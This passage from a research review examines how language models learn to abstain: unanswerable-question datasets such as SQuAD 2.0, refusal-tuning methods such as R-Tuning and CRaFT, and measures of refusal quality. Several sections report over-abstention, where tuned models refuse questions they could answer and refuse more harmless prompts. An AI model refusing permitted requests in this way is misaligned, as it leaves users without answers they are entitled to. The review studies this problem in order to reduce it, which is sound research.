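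This reward does not teach a model to be unsure about the masked image. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and on the whole image the model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. If its output on the masked image is uniform, the divergence is 0.70. If it instead gives the second answer 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the divergence is 2.46, so a confident wrong answer gets a larger reward than uncertainty. Wang and colleagues even penalize high entropy on both the whole and masked images, because they found that rising entropy was an early sign of training breaking down. Training still broke down when they put too much weight on the divergence, and average accuracy fell from 47.9% to 34.4%. It broke down sooner with completely black images.

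*Perception Without Engagement* (2026) uses a similar reward for video, but it treats the output on the damaged video as fixed. Training moves the output on the original video away from that fixed output, so it doesn't directly teach the model how to respond when the video is damaged.

Rezaei, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *CPPO*, come closer to the pairing in VisFIS. They create one altered image that should keep the necessary information and another that should lose it. For each selected word or word fragment in a correct response, the loss is

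−ln [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ))],

where s⁺ and s⁻ measure how similar the model's output on the original image is to its output on the information-preserving and information-removing versions, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when the first similarity rises and the second falls. The method applies it only where masking the image raises the entropy most, since those parts of the response probably depend on what the model sees. It raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 40.0% for a small model and from 46.7% to 48.2% for a larger one.

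Rezaei and colleagues checked the alterations by testing an untrained model on them. Its average accuracy was 42.1% on the original images, about 41% after information-preserving changes to color, sharpness or angle, and 26–27% after masking 80% of the image or cropping away 70%. Masking and cropping remove more information, but they also look different from the other changes, so a model could learn to change its output whenever it sees a large mask or a tight crop and to ignore a change of color. That shortcut would be less useful if the information-preserving group also included images with masks over irrelevant regions.

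Another problem with applying maximum entropy directly to a language model's text is that the distribution at each step covers every token in the vocabulary. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) uses such an objective to make models forget particular training examples, pushing each next-token prediction towards uniform. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that simply rewarding entropy pulls a model towards a uniform distribution over its whole vocabulary.

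A classifier with three labels can express uncertainty by giving each label equal probability, but a language model that gave every token equal probability would produce gibberish. A language model that reliably replies "The passage doesn't say where John married" has low entropy at almost every token, so rewarding high entropy would discourage the response the user needs. Language models need training examples in which abstaining is the correct answer.

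## What do models learn from unanswerable questions?

The most direct way to teach a model to abstain is to train it on a mix of answerable questions and questions labelled "no answer". A model that selects its answer from a passage can then choose "no answer" instead of expressing doubt by spreading probability over wrong answers. As with outliers and masks, what the model learns depends on how the unanswerable examples differ from the answerable ones.

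### Questions written to look answerable

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, the best-known collection of unanswerable questions. It adds 53,775 of them to SQuAD's existing questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Paid workers wrote up to five per paragraph. Each question had to be about the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain something a reader could mistake for the answer. The workers also saw answerable questions about the same paragraph, which encouraged them to write in a similar style.

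One paragraph mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales. A worker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't say, but a careless reader might choose the Bald Eagle Protection Act. When models or people wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they chose a plausible wrong answer like this one about half the time.

These rules made the questions much harder than automatically produced ones. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained and tested the same model on three kinds of unanswerable question. Its F1 score was 67.6 on questions that people wrote, 83.0 on questions paired with other paragraphs from the same article, and 89.6 on questions that a program made by swapping names, numbers and antonyms in existing ones.

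The first models trained on SQuAD 2.0 date from 2018 to 2020, so their scores are outdated. Their mistakes are still useful because they show what the models did and didn't learn from the training data.

### Scoring "no answer" against the best span

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, handles unanswerable questions with a small addition to its usual method. It reads the question and passage together and represents the word at position i as a vector T_i. During training, it learns one vector, S, for finding where an answer starts and another, E, for finding where it ends. A span from word i to word j gets the score

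S·T_i + E·T_j.

The input also begins with a marker that isn't part of the text, represented by a vector C. When a question is unanswerable, the training label puts both the start and the end of the answer on this marker. The score for "no answer" is therefore S·C + E·C, and the model gives its best span only if

max (S·T_i + E·T_j) > S·C + E·C + τ,

where τ is a threshold that developers set using labelled examples. Suppose the passage says only that John was born in New York, and the question is where he married. If "New York" scores 5.2 and "no answer" scores 6.0, the model abstains at τ = 0 but answers "New York" at τ = −1.

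The models that Rajpurkar's team tested on SQuAD 2.0 predicted the probability that a question was unanswerable, and abstained when that probability passed a threshold. The best threshold depends on how common unanswerable questions are. They make up a third of the training questions but about half of the test questions, so the odds that a question is unanswerable are twice as high on the test. A model whose probabilities fit the training data should therefore abstain on the test whenever its no-answer probability exceeds 1/3, rather than 1/2. A developer who doesn't know how often users will ask unanswerable questions can't set this threshold reliably.

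SQuAD 2.0 gives full marks for abstaining on an unanswerable question and none for any other response. A model that always abstained would get an F1 score of 48.9 on the test. The best of the three models Rajpurkar's team tested scored 66.3, and people scored 89.5. By January 2021, several models had scored higher than people.

With either method, the "no answer" score can rise in response to any feature of the question or passage that often appeared with that label in training, so the model doesn't have to check whether the passage contains the answer.

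### How much the question gives away

One possible cue is the wording of the question. Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, trained a classifier to predict whether questions were answerable without seeing the text. They compared it with the predictions of strong question-answering models that did see the text, and with always choosing the more common label. They did this for SQuAD 2.0 and for two datasets, Natural Questions and TyDi QA, in which people asked questions because they wanted to know the answer:

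| Accuracy on answerable or not | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | 50.0% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| Question only | 63.0% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Question and text | 94.1% | 82.5% | 79.4% |

On SQuAD 2.0, a model given only the question scored 13 points above the majority rate, so the wording contains some clues. Adding the text raised accuracy by another 31 points, so a model given both can't have relied mainly on the wording. On the other two datasets, the text added only 9 or 10 points, but the task was also harder because those models had to search whole articles.

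Low accuracy from a classifier given only the question doesn't rule out cues that depend on the question and passage together. For example, a model might abstain whenever an important word in the question has no match in the passage. Asked "Where did John marry?", it would wrongly abstain if the passage were "John was born in New York. He tied the knot in Boston", because no form of "marry" appears. If the passage were "John was born in New York. Mary married in Boston", it would wrongly answer "Boston", because "John" and "married" both appear. The classifier can't use this rule because it isn't given the passage.

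Such a rule could do well on SQuAD 2.0. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 100 of the unanswerable questions and found that 21 replaced a name, number or date from the passage with another. For example, one passage mentions a "Third Assessment Report", and the question asks about the fourth. Another 20 used an antonym, and 9 added or removed a negation. So in half of the sample, a small change to something from the passage made the question unanswerable.

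### Confused questions and missing facts

Yatskar (2018), in *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, sorted unanswerable questions by what was wrong with them. He compared 230 from SQuAD 2.0 with 73 from QuAC, a dataset of conversations in which the person asking can't see the passage:

| Type | Example | SQuAD 2.0 | QuAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity salad | A nonsensical question that jumbles names from the passage or invents new ones | 21.3% | 5.5% |
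| False premise | "When is the correlation positive?", when the passage says it is strictly negative | 21.3% | 0% |
| Content negation | Who didn't cause the end of the Holy Roman Empire? | 16.1% | 0% |
| Missing information | The record high in January, when an article on temperature extremes doesn't give it | 16.1% | 71.2% |
| Topic error | The number of earthquakes in California, when the article is about Southern California | 13.5% | 16.4% |
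| Answerable after all | | 10.9% | 6.8% |

Only about 16% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions lacked a fact that one might expect the passage to contain, or about 30% if topic errors are included. Most of the rest were confused in some way that a longer passage wouldn't fix. A question with a false premise needs a correction, but SQuAD 2.0 gives it the same label as a question about a missing fact. A model can therefore get a high score mainly by detecting confused questions. Asai and Choi suggest that this is why models recognized SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions so easily once given the passage.

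Labeling errors also limit how much a high score can mean. According to the two manual checks, between 7% and 11% of the questions labeled "unanswerable" do have answers. About half the development questions have that label, so a reader who judged every question correctly would agree with only about 95–96% of all the labels, even if the other labels were all correct. The 94.1% in Asai and Choi's table is almost that high.

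Yatskar also tested whether training on one dataset helped with another. A model trained on SQuAD 2.0 got an F1 score of 34.3 on QuAC, compared with 60.6 for one trained on QuAC itself. A model trained on QuAC scored 25.4 on SQuAD 2.0, about half of what a model would get by always abstaining. The training clearly didn't transfer well, but the datasets differ in more than their unanswerable questions, since QuAC's questions refer back to earlier ones.

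### Simple questions about single sentences

Sulem and colleagues tested abstention more directly. They took sentences in which annotators had marked events, times and places, and asked when or where each event happened. One easy case is "When was the arrest?" for the sentence "He was arrested for his crimes", which mentions no time. The harder, "competitive" questions use sentences that mention a time or place that could be mistaken for the answer. For example, "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election" mentions Mexico but doesn't say where she lost her seat.

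A version of BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored 80.96 on that dataset's development questions. On the new sentences, it scored 28.46 on the easy unanswerable questions and 20.8 on the harder ones. Each unanswerable question earns either full marks or nothing, so the model abstained on 70 of 246 easy questions and 52 of 250 harder ones.

The new material was harder for the model even when the questions were answerable, with a score of 62.39 compared with 83.53 on SQuAD 2.0. But its score on unanswerable questions fell far more, from 78.40. Every unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 was supposed to come with a plausible wrong answer, so the model had little practice with passages that contained nothing of the type the question asked for. It had also trained on paragraphs, while the new passages were single sentences. A model that had learned to check whether the text gives the time of an event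 should have coped with both changes.

Sulem's team then tried training BERT on a different task first. In textual entailment, the task in SNLI, a model labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. If the first sentence is "John was born in New York", it entails "John was born in America", contradicts "John was born in Boston" and is neutral about "John married in New York". The researchers trained BERT on about 393,000 such pairs and then on SQuAD 2.0. They also tried a version with only two labels, contradiction and everything else:

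| Training | SQuAD 2.0 | New sentences: answerable | Unanswerable, easy | Unanswerable, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 only | 80.96 | 62.39 | 28.46 | 20.80 |
| Two-label entailment, then SQuAD 2.0 | 82.60 | 78.13 | 47.15 | 26.00 |
| Three-label entailment, then SQuAD 2.0 | 81.92 | 71.68 | 75.61 | 46.40 |

Both versions used the same sentence pairs, so the difference between them must come from the labels. With three labels, BERT had to distinguish what a sentence implies from what it leaves open. With two labels, "John was born in America" and "John married in New York" had the same label, so BERT had no reason to learn the difference. A reader needs that distinction when asked where John married. Answering "New York" is reasonable only if the passage implies that he married there, and it isn't enough that nothing in the passage rules it out.

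This may also explain why the two-label version did slightly better on SQuAD 2.0, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Many of that dataset's unanswerable questions conflict with the passage, so practice in spotting contradictions helps there. It helps less when a sentence doesn't mention the time of an arrest.

It is less clear whether the model needs "neutral" as a separate label. Another two-label version, with neutral and contradiction grouped together, would also have taught BERT to separate what a text implies from everything else. Sulem and colleagues trained such a version on entailment but didn't test it on questions. Even the three-label version still answered more than half of the harder questions, so a decoy of the right type often misled it.

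### Passages on the right topic

SQuAD 2.0's questions helped more in *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva, 2024), which studied systems that search for a passage and then answer from it. Earlier researchers had trained such systems to abstain by pairing questions with random passages, much as Zhang, Ho and Vasconcelos paired questions with random images. Abdumalikov's team trained the model T5-XL this way and tested it on two kinds of passage written by ChatGPT. One kind discussed the question without answering it. For the question of who plays King Joffrey, for example, it praised the performance without naming the actor. The other kind mentioned the right answer in an unrelated context, such as the actor painting in his apartment.

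| Unanswerable examples in training | Abstained: random passage | Discusses the question | Mentions the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 98.0% | 1.1% | 68.1% |
| Random passages and SQuAD 2.0 | 98.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The model trained only on random passages had learned to recognize irrelevant passages. It almost never abstained when the passage was on topic but didn't contain the answer, which is when abstaining matters most in a search system. Adding SQuAD 2.0's questions seems to have solved the problem completely.

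But the test was one-sided because none of the ChatGPT passages gave the answer. A model that abstained on anything in ChatGPT's style, or on any vague passage, would also have scored 100%. A ChatGPT passage that praised the performance and named Jack Gleeson as the actor would show whether the model could still answer. Still, if BERT failed on simple sentences because SQuAD 2.0 teaches nothing general, T5-XL's result is hard to explain. T5-XL is larger than BERT and was trained on both irrelevant passages and near misses, so perhaps it needed the combination to learn a broader rule.

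### Sentences that resemble the question

If a model abstains because of a mismatch between the question and one sentence in the passage, adding a sentence with that kind of mismatch should make it abstain even when the passage still contains the answer. Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, using three models trained on SQuAD 2.0: BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and SpanBERT.

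One question asks what choice is "typically left independent" to keep a discussion abstract, and the passage gives the answer, "encoding". Tran and colleagues added a sentence that repeats most of the question but says that the "base64 choice is typically left not independent". A careful reader would ignore the added sentence because it conflicts with the question's wording and doesn't change the answer.

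Sentences like this lowered the models' F1 scores by 57 to 61 points. BERT's fell from 84.8 to 24.2. The models switched from a right answer to "unanswerable" on 38–45% of the questions, depending on the model, and to a wrong answer on another 18–23%. In terms of the two-sided criterion, the models became more likely to abstain after a change that removed no information.

Tran and colleagues suggest that the models base their decision mainly on the sentence that overlaps most with the question. This would work well on SQuAD 2.0. If a question contains an antonym or a swapped name, the most similar sentence in the passage usually exposes the conflict, and no other sentence contains an answer. Training on such questions would therefore have done little to teach the models to check the rest of the passage.

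A second experiment gives a more favourable picture of what they had learned. Here the added sentence was a distractor designed to attract a wrong answer, such as a sentence about a body of water to the west when the question asks about one to the east. The researchers compared models trained with and without unanswerable questions. All the test questions had answers, so they also tried removing the option to abstain:

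| F1 with a distracting sentence | Trained without unanswerable questions | Trained with them | Trained with them, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.8 | 55.2 | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 70.5 | 58.0 | 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 68.6 | 58.9 | 75.8 |

Models trained on unanswerable questions did worse when they could abstain, largely because they abstained on questions they had previously answered correctly. When they had to answer, they did 5–7 points better than models that had never seen an unanswerable question. Without distractors, the two groups were about equal. The advantage also appeared on four of five other datasets, but not on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

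Training on unanswerable questions made the models better at recognizing that a sentence about the west doesn't answer a question about the east. But they didn't learn to search the rest of the passage for the answer after rejecting that sentence. Forcing them to answer isn't a practical remedy, because they would then also answer questions that the passage leaves open.

The dataset's design may have contributed to this. SQuAD 2.0 varies the question but not the passage, so a model is never trained on the same question with and without the sentence that answers it. Majmudar and Filatova point out that its unanswerable questions have no answerable counterparts. Adding examples that pair the same question with two passages, one with the answer and one without, and both with sentences that nearly answer it, would remove the advantage of deciding from the most similar sentence alone.

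### Current models

Most current language models are general assistants not trained specifically for SQuAD 2.0, and many still answer its unanswerable questions. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered between 10% and 60% of the unanswerable questions and abstained on between 5% and 35% of the answerable ones.

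These differences partly reflect where each model sets its threshold for answering. Two versions of Ministral were almost equally good at ranking answerable questions above unanswerable ones, with AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.86. But the smaller version answered 28% of the unanswerable questions and abstained on 13% of the answerable ones, while the larger version answered 52% and abstained on 5%. As with BERT's τ, moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

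The same trade-off appears among leading models. *SAGE-QA* (2026) compared eight model configurations on 10,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions. A Gemini model matched the reference answer on 283 more answerable questions than a Claude model did, but it also answered 138 more unanswerable ones, so its overall score was 1.45 percentage points higher. Claude would be ahead if answering an unanswerable question were penalized slightly more than twice as heavily as missing a reference answer. Some of the answers counted as misses may also have been correct paraphrases.

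Additional training still helps. In *SAGE-QA*, two fine-tuned Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, answered almost the same number of answerable questions correctly, but the larger model abstained on 327 more unanswerable ones. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) trained smaller models using a stronger and a weaker model as teachers. After training, the smaller models abstained on 72–73% of the unanswerable questions, more often than the stronger teacher did.

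Ordinary training for assistants can have the opposite effect. Kirichenko and colleagues followed an open model, Tülu 3, through its stages of training. Learning from example conversations made it abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question, but much less often when the context lacked a necessary detail. They suggest that the example conversations included too few such cases.

Performance also varies on material other than SQuAD 2.0's paragraphs. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models on questions whose answers were missing from the passages a search had retrieved. GPT-5 mini abstained on 70% of these questions and attempted 98% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on 88% but attempted only 79% of the answerable ones. When GPT-5 mini could search repeatedly, its correct abstention rate fell to 53%, perhaps because more searching turned up more plausible decoys.

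In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), models had to match questions about a passage to a shared list of answers, from which the researchers had removed some of the correct ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose an answer for 21% of the questions whose answer had been removed, while Qwen models did so for at least 90%. The passage still contained the necessary information, so a model could work out the answer and see that it wasn't listed.

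## What does refusal tuning teach?

In refusal tuning, developers find out which questions a particular language model gets wrong, then fine-tune it to say that it doesn't know the answers. The aim is to stop the model from inventing facts. SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, by contrast, were not written with a particular model in mind. Whether refusal tuning also helps with inputs that lack information depends on what the model learns to associate with refusing.

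### How R-Tuning chooses its labels

The best-known version is *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023). It first has a model answer every question in a training set once. If the model's answer matches the dataset's, the question goes into a "certain" set, and otherwise it goes into an "uncertain" set. Each training example then contains the question, the correct answer and a follow-up asking whether the model is sure, and ends with "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain one. Fine-tuning applies ordinary cross-entropy to the answer and these closing words. When a user asks the tuned model a question, it answers and then completes the words "I am", and the probability it gives to "sure" contributes to a confidence score.

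Another version replaces the correct answers in the uncertain set with stock phrases such as "It is not known", so the model either answers or refuses. This can greatly reduce the number of correct answers. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, LLaMA-7B answered only 9.6% of questions and got 46% of those right. That is about 4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 33 after ordinary fine-tuning. The larger LLaMA-13B did better on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, where it answered 44% and got 87% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it got 67% of all the questions right. Both models are weak by current standards.

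### Ignorance is not insufficiency

R-Tuning's labels depend on whether the model gave the expected answer, not on whether the input determines one. These four cases show how the two come apart:

| | Model gives the expected answer | Model gives a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Input determines the answer** | The passage says John married in Boston, and the model says Boston. Label: "sure" | Asked where the architect Hippolyte Le Bas died, the model says Lyon instead of Paris. Label: "unsure" |
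| **Input leaves the answer open** | Ali lives in Paris, and the model says his country is France. Label: "sure" | The passage gives only John's birthplace, and the model says he married there. Label: "unsure" |

The labels match whether the input has enough information only in the top-left and bottom-right cells. Ali might live in Paris, Texas, but the model's guess agrees with the dataset, so training makes the model more confident. The question of where Le Bas died has one answer, which can be found in an encyclopedia. But after training with stock phrases, Zhang and colleagues' model replied that it was "impossible to know."

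Luck also affects the labels, because the model answers each training question only once. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B got 26.8% of MMLU test questions right, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so many of its "I am sure" labels probably came from lucky guesses. In a variant called R-Tuning-U, the model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions with the most varied answers are labeled "unsure", without comparing any answers with the dataset.

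### What a refusal can attach to

During fine-tuning, a model can learn to refuse based on any feature that predicts the refusal labels. That feature should be whether the model can recall the fact, but the topic may predict the labels nearly as well. Suppose the training set has 500 questions about birthdays and 500 about capital cities, and the model gets 90% of the birthdays and 10% of the capitals wrong. If the questions it gets wrong are labeled for refusal, a model that refused every birthday question and answered every capital question would match 900 of the 1,000 labels. It would also refuse to give Einstein's birthday, even if it could recall the date. The model could also learn to refuse based on unusual names, or on the form of the question if it often gets "how many" questions wrong.

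After R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B refused 96–98% of the questions in three collections of unanswerable questions, compared with 2–12% after ordinary fine-tuning. Unusual names make this result hard to interpret. One collection asks about invented things, such as the lifespan of an animal called the Leogoteo. Refusing is correct here, but a model that refused any question containing an unfamiliar word would do just as well, because Zhang's team used only the unanswerable questions. Adding questions about real but obscure animals would show whether the model refuses just because a word is unfamiliar. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) used equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The fine-tuned model that caught the most unanswerable questions also had the lowest precision, meaning that a larger share of its refusals were mistaken.

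The kind of mistake used in training also matters. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that draw on the model's associations with the subject from those that don't. A LLaMA model trained to refuse on the unassociated kind refused 82% of new questions of that kind. Training on the associated kind generalized poorly, and the model refused only 23.5% of questions of the unassociated kind. These results are consistent with the model learning to refuse when a subject is unfamiliar, which wouldn't help when it knows a lot about a person but not the fact in question.

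Refusal can depend on an instruction in the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question was unanswerable. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

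Refusal tuning often makes models refuse questions they used to answer correctly. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which accuracy on trivia questions fell from 45% to 29%. The paper attributes this excessive refusal partly to conflicting labels. For example, a model may be able to answer where one architect died but not where another did. It may represent the two questions almost identically, yet be trained to answer one and refuse the other.

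If the model can't tell such questions apart, its best forecast is a mixture of the two responses. Let r be the share of these questions with a refusal label, and p the probability that the model would give the right answer if it had to answer. The refusal then gets probability r, and the right answer gets (1 − r)p. The refusal is more likely when

r > p/(1 + p).

For p = 0.7, this happens when r exceeds 0.41. A model that always gives its most likely response would then refuse, even if most of the similar training questions had answers. The refusal has an advantage because it is the same for every question. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, four out of five refusal-tuning examples had refusal labels. For questions the model couldn't tell apart, r would be about 0.8, which exceeds the threshold for any p.

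An "I don't know" label can also go out of date during training, and it may then teach the model to refuse a question just as it becomes able to answer it. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered well. This raised its probability of the right answer on 69% of the MMLU questions for which that probability had been below one half. The share was less than a quarter on TriviaQA, whose questions have no answer options.

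Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, leaves out the examples most likely to cause these conflicts. It measures how often the model answers each question correctly and how consistent its answers are. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model on the questions that the model answers correctly and consistently, and retests the copy on all the questions. Among the questions the model usually got wrong, CRaFT discards those on which the copy improved and, of the rest, labels those with the least consistent answers "I don't know". Among the questions the model usually got right, it keeps those with the most consistent answers. CRaFT then trains the original model on this selection.

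The table shows the percentages of right and wrong answers for Llama 3 8B. The model refused the remaining questions.

| Test | Original model (right/wrong) | Labels based on correctness alone | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8/33.1 | 63.9/21.6 | 53.3/9.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (not used in training) | 80.6/19.5 | 79.4/16.2 | 74.1/12.7 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8/33.2 | 45.4/13.2 | 43.5/10.9 |
| Natural Questions (not used in training) | 40.3/59.7 | 17.2/25.6 | 19.0/27.5 |

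CRaFT gave fewer right answers than the simpler method on three of the four tests, so it didn't cure over-abstention. On the same three tests, it also gave fewer wrong answers. To weigh the right answers lost against the wrong ones avoided, Zhu and colleagues use a score that works out to

right − wrong × (original right/original wrong).

Refusing at random scores zero because it removes right and wrong answers in their original proportions. On MMLU, CRaFT scored 34.0 and the simpler method 20.4. On Natural Questions, they scored 0.4 and −0.1, about what the original model would have scored by refusing at random. Telling the original model to say "I don't know" when it didn't know scored 5.0.

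CRaFT also leaves out consistent mistakes. gpt-4o-mini expanded AFC as "Asian Football Confederation" every time van Buuren asked, so its answers gave no sign of doubt. CRaFT would give priority to questions with less consistent answers, so the model would get little training in refusing when it is confidently wrong.

### Transfer and the comparison with a threshold

Refusal tuning can still teach something that carries over to new tasks. Training on MMLU with CRaFT reduced wrong answers on ARC-Challenge by about a third and right answers by only 8%. Zhang and colleagues trained models on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval, where R-Tuning had higher average precision than ordinary fine-tuning at all three model sizes. Average precision is higher when a model gets more answers right and ranks those above its wrong ones. Transfer from a single dataset was less reliable.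 On ParaRel topics left out of training, R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's average precision from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered LLaMA-7B's from 78.1 to 74.6.

A developer could use a confidence threshold instead of refusal tuning. To test this, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models normally, asked each question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as the confidence. R-Tuning-U had higher average precision in all 12 comparisons, across three models and two datasets. For LLaMA-13B on new ParaRel topics, R-Tuning-U scored 80.9 and the threshold method scored 69.1. R-Tuning-U also avoids generating ten answers for every question.

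Part of this advantage came from more accurate answers rather than better judgement of them. R-Tuning-U's confidence was usually worse at ranking the ordinary model's answers than asking ten times. The judgement a model learns therefore seems tied to its own answers. That is useful for facts it may have forgotten. A confidence score also lets the developer choose the abstention threshold after training, whereas a stock refusal fixes it during training.

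### Refusing when a search fails

Many systems search for relevant passages before answering, and refusal tuning can work badly when the search fails. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested which factual questions Qwen2.5-7B could answer from memory. They then gave it the questions with either ten irrelevant passages or nine irrelevant passages and one helpful one. They compared R-Tuning with fine-tuning that includes irrelevant passages in the examples and trains the model to answer if it knows the fact and refuse otherwise.

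| Training | Refused, ten irrelevant passages | Share of those refusals that were appropriate | Over-abstention, ten irrelevant passages | Over-abstention, one helpful passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal tuning | 36.3% | 50.5% | 35.5% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 71.7% | 52.1% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| With irrelevant passages | 42.3% | 67.7% | 27.0% | 17.1% |

Here, over-abstention is the share of questions the model could have answered correctly but refused. R-Tuning almost doubled the number of refusals, but the share that were appropriate hardly changed, so the training mostly made the model more likely to refuse in general. These refusals would be correct if the user wanted answers based only on the passages, but then the model should refuse every question in that test, including those it could answer from memory.

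Training with irrelevant passages made the refusals more accurate, but it also caused the most over-abstention when a passage contained the answer. The training examples had no helpful passages, so the model could learn to ignore passages. A version trained on both helpful and irrelevant passages never refused when it had a helpful one, but it refused only 6% of questions when all ten passages were irrelevant.

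Zhou and colleagues got a better balance by adding an uncertainty check after tuning. It compares the model's uncertainty with and without the passages to determine whether the model should answer from memory, use the passages or abstain. When they applied this check to the model trained with irrelevant passages and tested it with ten irrelevant passages, over-abstention was 17.6%, compared with 46.2% for a single uncertainty threshold.

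### Separating better refusals from more refusals

A prompt that asks for caution can make a model refuse more often without making it better at choosing what to refuse. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Refusal Index to separate the two. The model is first allowed to answer or refuse each question. The researchers then repeat only the questions it refused and require an answer. They sort the questions into four groups by whether the model first refused and whether its answer was wrong.

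To turn these four counts into an index, Pan and colleagues assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for how inclined the model is to refuse and one for how likely it is to be wrong. The scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The researchers find the ρ that best fits the counts and convert it into a rank correlation:

RI = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2).

Suppose a model refuses 500 of 1,000 questions and would get 500 wrong if it answered them all. If it would get 250 of the refused questions wrong, its refusals are unrelated to whether it would be wrong, and the index is 0. If it would get 375 of them wrong, the index is 0.69, and if it would get all 500 wrong, the index is 1.

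Pan and colleagues tested five models with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. The refusal rate varied by an average of 39% of its mean, but the index varied by only 9%. The prompts mostly changed how often the models refused, rather than how well they chose when to refuse. Across 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, accuracy explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index. The study did not compare the same model before and after refusal tuning, but the index would suit that comparison well.

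The index is less suited to inputs that lack enough information. If a passage doesn't say where John married, there is no right answer for grading the second pass. Pan's team therefore mixed such questions with an equal number of ordinary factual ones. The average index for five models was 0.48 on the factual questions alone, 0.32 when half the questions came with passages that lacked the answer, and 0.24 when half came with passages that contradicted themselves. Evidently, a model that refuses sensibly when answering from memory may not do so when answering from a passage.

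### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

Models also decline dangerous requests, often in words like those they use when they don't know something. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four similar prompts to compare these two kinds of refusal. One prompt might ask for a fictional person's phone number and another for a real person's private number. Each has a counterpart that the model should answer. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations to separate dangerous requests from their harmless counterparts. The same classifier separated unknowable questions from their answerable counterparts with 81–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the unknowable questions was only 58–63% accurate on the dangerous requests. The two kinds of refusal therefore share a general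 signal, though not equally.

Training one kind of refusal can also affect the other. Son and colleagues used CRaFT for knowledge refusals and a dataset called FalseReject for safety refusals, which also aims to prevent needless refusals of harmless requests. The results for Llama 3 8B were:

| Training | Maths problems right (GSM8K) | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
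| None | 65.5% | 63.1% | 19.8% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge only | 42.3% | 51.6% | 8.7% | 59.6% |
| Safety only | 50.3% | 48.5% | 19.2% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 66.6% | 57.5% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 35.3% | 42.2% | 8.3% | 74.8% |

Knowledge training alone more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts in one model, although its purpose was unrelated to safety. The refusal rate also rose in a Qwen model, from 35% to 55%, but fell in a Gemma model, from 83% to 69%. All three models refused far fewer harmless prompts when safety training came last than when knowledge training did.

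Son and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses answers in general if knowledge training follows it. Another possible explanation is that training on FalseReject last corrects the over-abstention caused by the knowledge stage, because FalseReject teaches models to answer harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. CRaFT has no examples chosen to teach a model to answer questions that resemble ones it should refuse.

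### Rewriting the examples that matter most

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, looked for the individual training examples that most affect abstention. They fine-tuned four small models on 64,000 examples from a general collection of instructions and responses. For each example z, they estimated how giving it slightly more weight would change f, the average log-probability of suitable abstentions on 300 test questions:

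I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Here, θ is the model's parameters, L is the loss on the example, and H describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A positive value means that giving the example more weight is predicted to make the model abstain more readily. One example with a negative value contained a question about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know?" and a response that compared them anyway.

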